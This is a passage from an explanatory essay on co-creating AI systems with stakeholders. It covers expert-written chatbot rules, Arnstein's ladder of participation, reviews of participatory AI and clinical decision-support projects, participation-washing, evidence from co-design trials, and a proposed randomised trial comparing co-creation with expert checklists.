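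The group agreed on five values, such as respecting the reader's time and not talking down to people, and turned them into 12 rules. The developers then changed the chatbot's answers from conversational replies to impersonal text that opens with a short summary. Most of the rules are specific enough for a reader to check, unlike many of VALIDATE's. Enni and colleagues did not test how reliably the model follows the 12 rules or whether readers prefer the new answers. The encyclopedia's management cares more than the editors about reaching young and less educated readers, and it can overrule them.

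Provoking experts with bad examples could be useful elsewhere, because a neurologist may well recognise a terrible explanation even if they can't describe a good one.

### A product without a single setting

The encyclopedia's editors did not want the chatbot to address readers or make assumptions about them, while OpenAI's mental health experts wanted it to ask users how they were feeling and how safe they were. Both groups were probably right about their own setting, but the same person may use ChatGPT as both an encyclopedia and a confidant.

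The best answer to a question can depend on who is asking. "How long does a manic episode last?" could come from a student with homework, a worried sister or a person who has not slept for four days. An impersonal summary suits the student, but a few careful questions might help the person who hasn't slept. The developers of a stroke tool can avoid this problem by specifying the user, the decision and the moment of use, as the experts who examined exAID and XPRS demanded. A general model would lose most of its usefulness if its maker restricted it in this way.

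Experts can write conditional rules, for example that the model should ask about safety if the user shows signs of distress. The model then has to detect when the condition is met. Imagine that 1,000 people ask about manic episodes and 20 of them are in a crisis. If the model detects 18 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, it asks 49 people unnecessary questions and gives two people in danger only general information. Making it more sensitive would help those two but lead to more unnecessary questions. Clinicians can say how bad each mistake is, but the company chooses the threshold for asking, which applies to all users.

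All but two of the 22 PolicyPad experts worked in the United States, and Feng and colleagues warn that the resulting rules may not suit other countries. For example, the right warning about confidentiality depends on local law. The researchers propose holding regular meetings of many groups, including parents and workers as well as professionals, and then combining the results. More groups would identify more settings but also produce more conflicting rules, and combining those rules raises the same problems as combining experts' rankings of requirements.

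Alternatively, the company that makes the model could set only the rules that should apply everywhere and let the organisations that build on it write the rest. The encyclopedia could write its own rules because it knew its readers and could refuse questions about trains. A clinic could likewise have its therapists write rules for its patients. But many people use a general chatbot directly, so only the company's rules apply to them.

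## How much influence do participants have, and does co-creation produce better systems?

Stakeholders can attend many workshops without influencing an AI system, because the developer can still make every important decision alone. Even when they do influence it, the system may not be better as a result. Researchers have examined participants' influence in several reviews, but they have hardly tested whether co-creation improves AI systems. The best evidence on results therefore comes from mental health care and health games.

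### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, published in a town planning journal in 1969, has eight rungs in three groups. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which adapts the ladder to AI, stresses that it describes how power is distributed, not how many people attend. The invented examples below concern a hospital that introduces a stroke tool.

| Rung | Group | Example |
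|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A patients' organisation runs the project and hires the developers. |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Patients hold most of the votes on how the project uses data. |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Patients and developers have to agree on the main decisions. |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two patients sit on a committee of twelve, which can outvote them. |
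| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Patients answer a survey, and the hospital decides what to do with the answers. |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Patients receive a leaflet. |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The hospital holds meetings to rid patients of their doubts. |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Patients join a board that exists to endorse the plan. |

Corbett and colleagues applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research on participatory AI and, according to Elmqvist and colleagues, found that most projects informed or consulted people without sharing control. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, add that many projects in the same review tried to "fix" participants' opinions, which is close to what Arnstein called therapy.

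A project can be on different rungs for different decisions. Neurologists might make the final decision on the screen layout but have no say in whether the hospital buys the software. A high rung doesn't guarantee a good system, because a patients' organisation in full control could still choose a poor model.

### What participants could decide in 80 projects

The most detailed review, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), covers 80 projects that reported using participatory methods, in fields such as education, healthcare and content moderation. The researchers found them by searching a large collection of computing research and the leading AI conferences. For each project, the review records why it involved people, what they could influence, who took part and in what form.

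| What happened | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The project collected preferences or values, for example in interviews | 68 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants were there to help set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its features or thresholds | 8 |
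| Community stakeholders took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

Of the 68 projects that collected preferences, 57 did so only once. Participants could usually comment on how an explanation looked, but rarely on what the model predicted or how many false alarms were acceptable.

The zero in the last row is partly a result of which projects the review covered. As Delgado and colleagues point out, these were AI projects by definition. If participants had rejected AI at the first meeting, the team would probably have had no AI system to write about, and the review would have missed the project. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) mentions exceptional cases in which communities did decide whether to use AI at all. The review therefore shows only that published projects rarely offered participants this choice.

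Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners behind these projects, and most of the obstacles they described were practical. University projects often had to fit into a semester, and relationships with a community could end when the grant ended. In companies, management set the targets, and one interviewee had to "fight more with management" to get stakeholders' interests considered. Another admitted that the team had started with the people it could reach easily and left out those it most wanted to help.

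### Has participation deepened since then?

Two reviews from 2026 give a partial answer for medicine. In *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies published between 2012 and February 2026. They screened 4,318 records and kept 37 studies in which clinical staff had helped develop, test or evaluate a decision support system.

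Clinicians in these studies influenced the data as well as the interface. In six studies, they helped identify the variables used to train the model, and in others they labelled data or pointed out that routine records were unreliable. But developers made most decisions about the model and its algorithm. Most projects involved staff only in particular phases, usually design or evaluation, after the system's purpose was settled.

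Physicians took part in nearly all the studies and nurses less often. Rambach and colleagues argue that this imbalance can affect the model as well as the fairness of the process. A nurse may notice small changes in a patient's behaviour that nobody enters in a structured field of the record. If no nurse takes part, the developers may not realise that their data lack this information.

The other review, *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools for cancer* (Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026), examined the involvement of patients, families and the public. It included 40 studies from 2010 to 2025, selected from 2,742 records in four databases. Of these studies, 32 concerned early stages such as design and first tests, and 10 dealt with introducing a tool into care (some covered both). None involved participants in governing or monitoring a tool after its introduction.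 Policymakers and other system-level decision-makers took part in only four. The review provides little evidence about AI itself, because only two of the 40 studies explicitly used AI or data-driven methods. Most were about apps, websites and remote consultations.

Neither review can establish a trend, because both mix old and new studies. Rambach and colleagues also deliberately included projects that only consulted staff, partly because so few teams described their work as participatory. Many publications devote only a few lines to participation, so some participants may have had more influence than the articles report. Still, at least 17 of the 37 studies on decision support date from 2024 or later, and the review contains no sign that clinicians have generally gained a say over a system's purpose. Self-described participatory projects are no longer rare, however. *Voices in the Loop*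 (2026) maps 131 of them from public documents.

### Participation washing

The word "participation" can mislead if participants have little power. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", which has come to mean consulting people to lend a project legitimacy without giving them any power over it. There is a precedent in urban planning, where workshops that cities require before granting a permit can become a performance, after which the experts ignore what residents asked for.

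Sloane and colleagues distinguish three forms of participation. In participation as work, people improve AI systems by labelling images, solving CAPTCHAs, or stepping in when software fails. Many do this without pay or even without knowing it. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views in short episodes. In participation as justice, designers and communities work together over a long period and both benefit. They want developers to ask for consent to participation as work, adapt consultation to each setting, and claim participation as justice only if the claim is sincere.

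They also argue that washing is more likely because companies want to sell one product everywhere. Suppose a company designs a stroke tool with the staff of a city hospital and then sells it to 200 other hospitals. The company can truthfully advertise that clinicians helped design the tool, but nobody has consulted the clinicians at the other 200. Consulting them would cost money at each new site, and the business depends on adding sites cheaply.

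One practitioner interviewed by Delgado and colleagues replied to such criticism that "participatory" often meant two hours in practice, but that this was "better than nothing". CanRisk, a tool that predicts the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, supports this view. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *From bedside to bench* that, after its release, general practitioners said the online form took longer to fill in than a typical appointment. They suggest that earlier and more intensive involvement might have prevented the problem, but even a short session timing a few doctors as they filled in the form would probably have revealed it.

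The reply is convincing for faults like this one, which participants can spot quickly and developers have every reason to fix. It is weaker when participants object to something the developer wants. Consultation can then leave them worse off than none at all, because the developer can answer later critics by saying that stakeholders took part. Two hours of consultation may be enough to improve a form, but it doesn't show that patients approved of the product.

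Developers could show the difference by publishing what participants asked for, what the team did about each request, and which decisions were never open to discussion. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes giving communities formal rights to veto a system and to share control at fixed points, from defining the problem to maintenance. The proposal is based on a literature review and four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, practitioners and advocates, and the paper has no data on how it would work. One participant said that monthly meetings would last only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Five of the 37 decision support studies reported paying participants or giving them protected working time.

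Formal rights would also leave some people out. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 people who influence AI without any direct relationship to a particular system, such as data workers and activists. They argue that people need information before they can consent, and consent before they can shape the outcome. People whose online posts end up in a training set usually have no information, consent or influence, and there are too many of them for a developer to invite them all to a workshop.

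### Satisfied participants and changed requirements

Saying that co-creation "works" can mean at least four things, each of which can happen without the others: participants are satisfied, the requirements change, people adopt the system, or the system performs better and does less harm.

Participants are often satisfied. In *‘That Essence of Empowerment’*, nine people living with mental illness, 11 health professionals and four researchers in Sydney described co-designing a response to food insecurity. Their experience was mostly positive, with strong relationships and personal growth, but they also reported uncertainty and imbalances of power. *Optimizing Participant Engagement in Cyberhealth Co-Design* cites two systematic reviews with mixed results, including misunderstandings that led to conflict, raised expectations and poorer data. Most of this evidence is participants' own accounts,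 without a comparison group, and people who found a project pointless may have left before anyone asked for their views.

There is good evidence that involving participants changes requirements, because a team can compare its plans before and after the sessions. The melanoma experts' workshops led engineers to redefine the aim of their software, and encyclopedia editors turned a chatbot's friendly replies into impersonal summaries. Rambach and colleagues cite nine studies in which sessions with clinicians showed that developers' assumptions did not match clinical reasoning. These sessions led to specific revisions, some of them to the system's logic.

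Such before-and-after comparisons show that something changed, but not what the developers would have done without the participants. An experienced engineer with a good checklist might have found the same problem. A change also isn't necessarily an improvement. If doctors ask for a simpler screen and the developers remove a warning to make room, patients may be worse off.

### Adoption

Rambach and colleagues cite research that attributes the failure of health technologies largely to too little user involvement. If that is right, systems that clinicians helped to design should be more likely to end up in daily use. But none of the 37 studies provided systematic evidence on what happened in routine care. Most ended with a prototype or a test under artificial conditions.

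Individual cases can't fill this gap. In Berlin, developers left alerts out of the kidney risk score because of what physicians had told them, and most physicians hardly used the score. They might have used it more with alerts, or might have switched the alerts off. A hospital would have to introduce both versions to find out.

A hospital can adopt a tool for reasons unrelated to its design, for example because a manager orders staff to use it or because it comes free with other software. Researchers who study adoption should therefore count how often people use a tool when they have a choice.

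### Better performance or less harm

The strongest result for an AI system in the cases covered so far comes from the Pittsburgh food charity, whose jointly built algorithm distributed past donations more equitably than the staff had. But the test didn't include an algorithm that engineers had designed alone, which might have done just as well if they had instructed it to favour poorer areas.

Trials that compare AI systems built with and without stakeholders are hard to find, and none of these reviews describes one. Some authors nevertheless write as if co-creation were known to produce better systems. *The Right to AI* (2025) lists reduced diagnostic bias and greater trust as outcomes of the exAID project, although nobody in the project measured either.

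Better evidence exists outside AI. *The CORE study* (Palmer, Chondros and colleagues, 2021) was a randomised trial of co-design in community mental health services in Victoria, Australia. Nine teams from four organisations took part, along with 287 people with severe mental illness. Every team eventually used co-design, but the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of three that started nine months apart. This stepped-wedge design let the researchers compare teams that had started with teams that were still waiting.

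The co-design was thorough. The researchers collected good and bad experiences by telephone and explored them in focus groups. Participants then had six hours of training, followed by three two-hour meetings in which service users, carers and staff planned improvements together. Two researchers, one a former service user and the other a former carer, led the sessions. One service then redesigned its reception area, others updated their websites or voicemail messages, and one arranged for a second worker to step in when a client's usual worker was on leave.

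Participants valued being heard, but the people using the services did not recover better. Their average recovery score, on a scale from 24 to 120, was 86.5 before co-design began and 84.7 afterwards. After statistical adjustment, the difference was −1.7 points (95% confidence interval −3.8 to 0.4). The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of about 5.4 points, which this interval rules out.

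Palmer and colleagues suggest several explanations. Most of the changes were quick fixes that may not have addressed what matters for recovery, and participants had lived with their condition for 18 years on average. A friendlier reception area is unlikely to change the course of such an illness. An AI tool may be a fairer test of co-design, because its design directly affects a measurable result, such as whether a doctor recognises a wrong prediction. But the CORE trial made an easier comparison than the one developers face. It compared co-design with carrying on as usual, whereas developers have to choose between co-design and other ways of spending the same time.

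A second set of evidence comes from digital games that promote healthy habits. In *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games*, DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues (2016) combined 61 randomised studies of 58 games. They grouped the games by whether future players had no part in the design, only tested a finished version, or contributed from an early stage. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different scales.

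Games that involved players early improved behaviour by 0.08 standard deviations, enough for the average player to do better than about 53% of people who didn't get the game. Games that players had only tested improved it by 0.52, enough to do better than about 70%. Early involvement also went with smaller gains in players' confidence that they could change their habits (0.17, compared with 0.38 for games designed without players).

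This doesn't prove that involving players made the games worse. Players were randomly assigned to games, but the teams chose how to design them. Teams that chose early involvement may have had less money for programming or tackled habits that were harder to change. Games did better when players had influenced the levels or the challenge, and worse when players had acted as equal designers of the characters or the game world. Some of these patterns may be due to chance, because DeSmet and colleagues tested many such combinations. Still, it is plausible that players know better what is too hard than what will change their diet. For a stroke tool, this would be a reason to ask doctors which predictions they can act on before asking which colours they like.

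Other reviews also find no clear advantage from co-creation. *Digital Interventions Targeting Parents to Improve Early Childhood Movement* covers 38 programmes, of which 24 had involved their users in some way. Of these, 16 (67%) showed some effect, compared with 10 of the other 14 (71%). This difference is too small to be meaningful, because one fewer success in the smaller group would have reversed the order. The review also counted a programme as co-designed even if its makers had only tested the content on a few parents, so the 67% figure could understate the success rate of programmes with deeper involvement.

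In *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research*, 13 of the 14 studies that assessed results reported a significant benefit. None of them tested whether participation had caused it, and researchers are more likely to publish successes. *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted*, which summarises other reviews, found only one review that had combined results statistically. That review covered digital games and found no advantage for those designed with participants.

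Together, these studies give little support to the general claim that co-design improves results, and they show that satisfied participants and real changes are not enough to establish it. None of them tested whether co-creation works for AI, so they don't show that it fails there. They also don't affect the moral argument for co-creation.

### A trial that could settle the question

Rambach and colleagues call for studies that compare different forms of participation, and the nutrition review calls for controlled trials that vary how much people take part. Trials in AI would randomise projects, because a team can't rebuild the same system without using what it learned in a workshop.

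Researchers could recruit pairs of similar projects, for instance two hospitals that both want a tool to predict infections after surgery. A coin toss would assign one project in each pair to co-creation with staff and patients. Specialists would examine the other project's design using an expert checklist such as the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. Both would receive the same data, money and time. If the co-creation team got an extra 170 hours, roughly what VALIDATE's workshops took, a better result might only show that extra work helps.

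The researchers would publish their measures before the first workshop, so that nobody could later pick the outcome that looked best.

| Outcome | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Staff and patients in both groups rate anonymously how fairly the project treated them. |
| Changed requirements | Specialists who don't know the group judge how important each change was. |
| Adoption | Six months after the introduction, the researchers count the share of suitable cases in which doctors chose to open the tool. |
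| Performance and harm | Doctors who did not help to design the tool use it on the same test cases, and the researchers count correct decisions and serious errors for each group of patients. |

The main difficulty is the number of projects the trial would need. Suppose doctors open such tools in 40% of suitable cases on average, and projects typically differ from that average by 20 percentage points. With 20 projects in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 64 projects in each group. Matching similar projects would reduce these numbers somewhat. A funder that already pays for many AI projects in hospitals could build random assignment into its grants.

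A cheaper version could give 40 small teams the same records and ask each to build a prototype to support the same decision. Doctors would then try the prototypes on past cases. This could show whether co-creation leads to better decisions, though not whether anyone would use the tools on a busy ward.

DeSmet and colleagues mention a more basic objection, that participatory design is too fluid for an experiment. Researchers may learn only during the process which features they should have held constant in the comparison group. But the trial only has to fix the resources, the assignment and the measures, so the participants and teams in each co-creation project can still decide what to discuss and build. The result would then apply to co-creation as teams practise it, including when workshops are run badly.

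A third group could hold a single two-hour consultation. If its systems were as good as those from full co-creation, the practitioner who called two hours "better than nothing" would have understated their value, at least for performance. If its systems were no better than the checklist group's, companies would have less reason to present such sessions as a safeguard.

The trial should also let participants stop a project and count this as a result rather than as missing data. Otherwise it would overlook abandoned projects, as the review of 80 projects did by including only systems that had lasted long enough for someone to describe them. If the co-creation group abandoned more projects, the researchers could look at the matching projects in the checklist group. If those tools harmed patients or went unused, the participants were probably right to stop.
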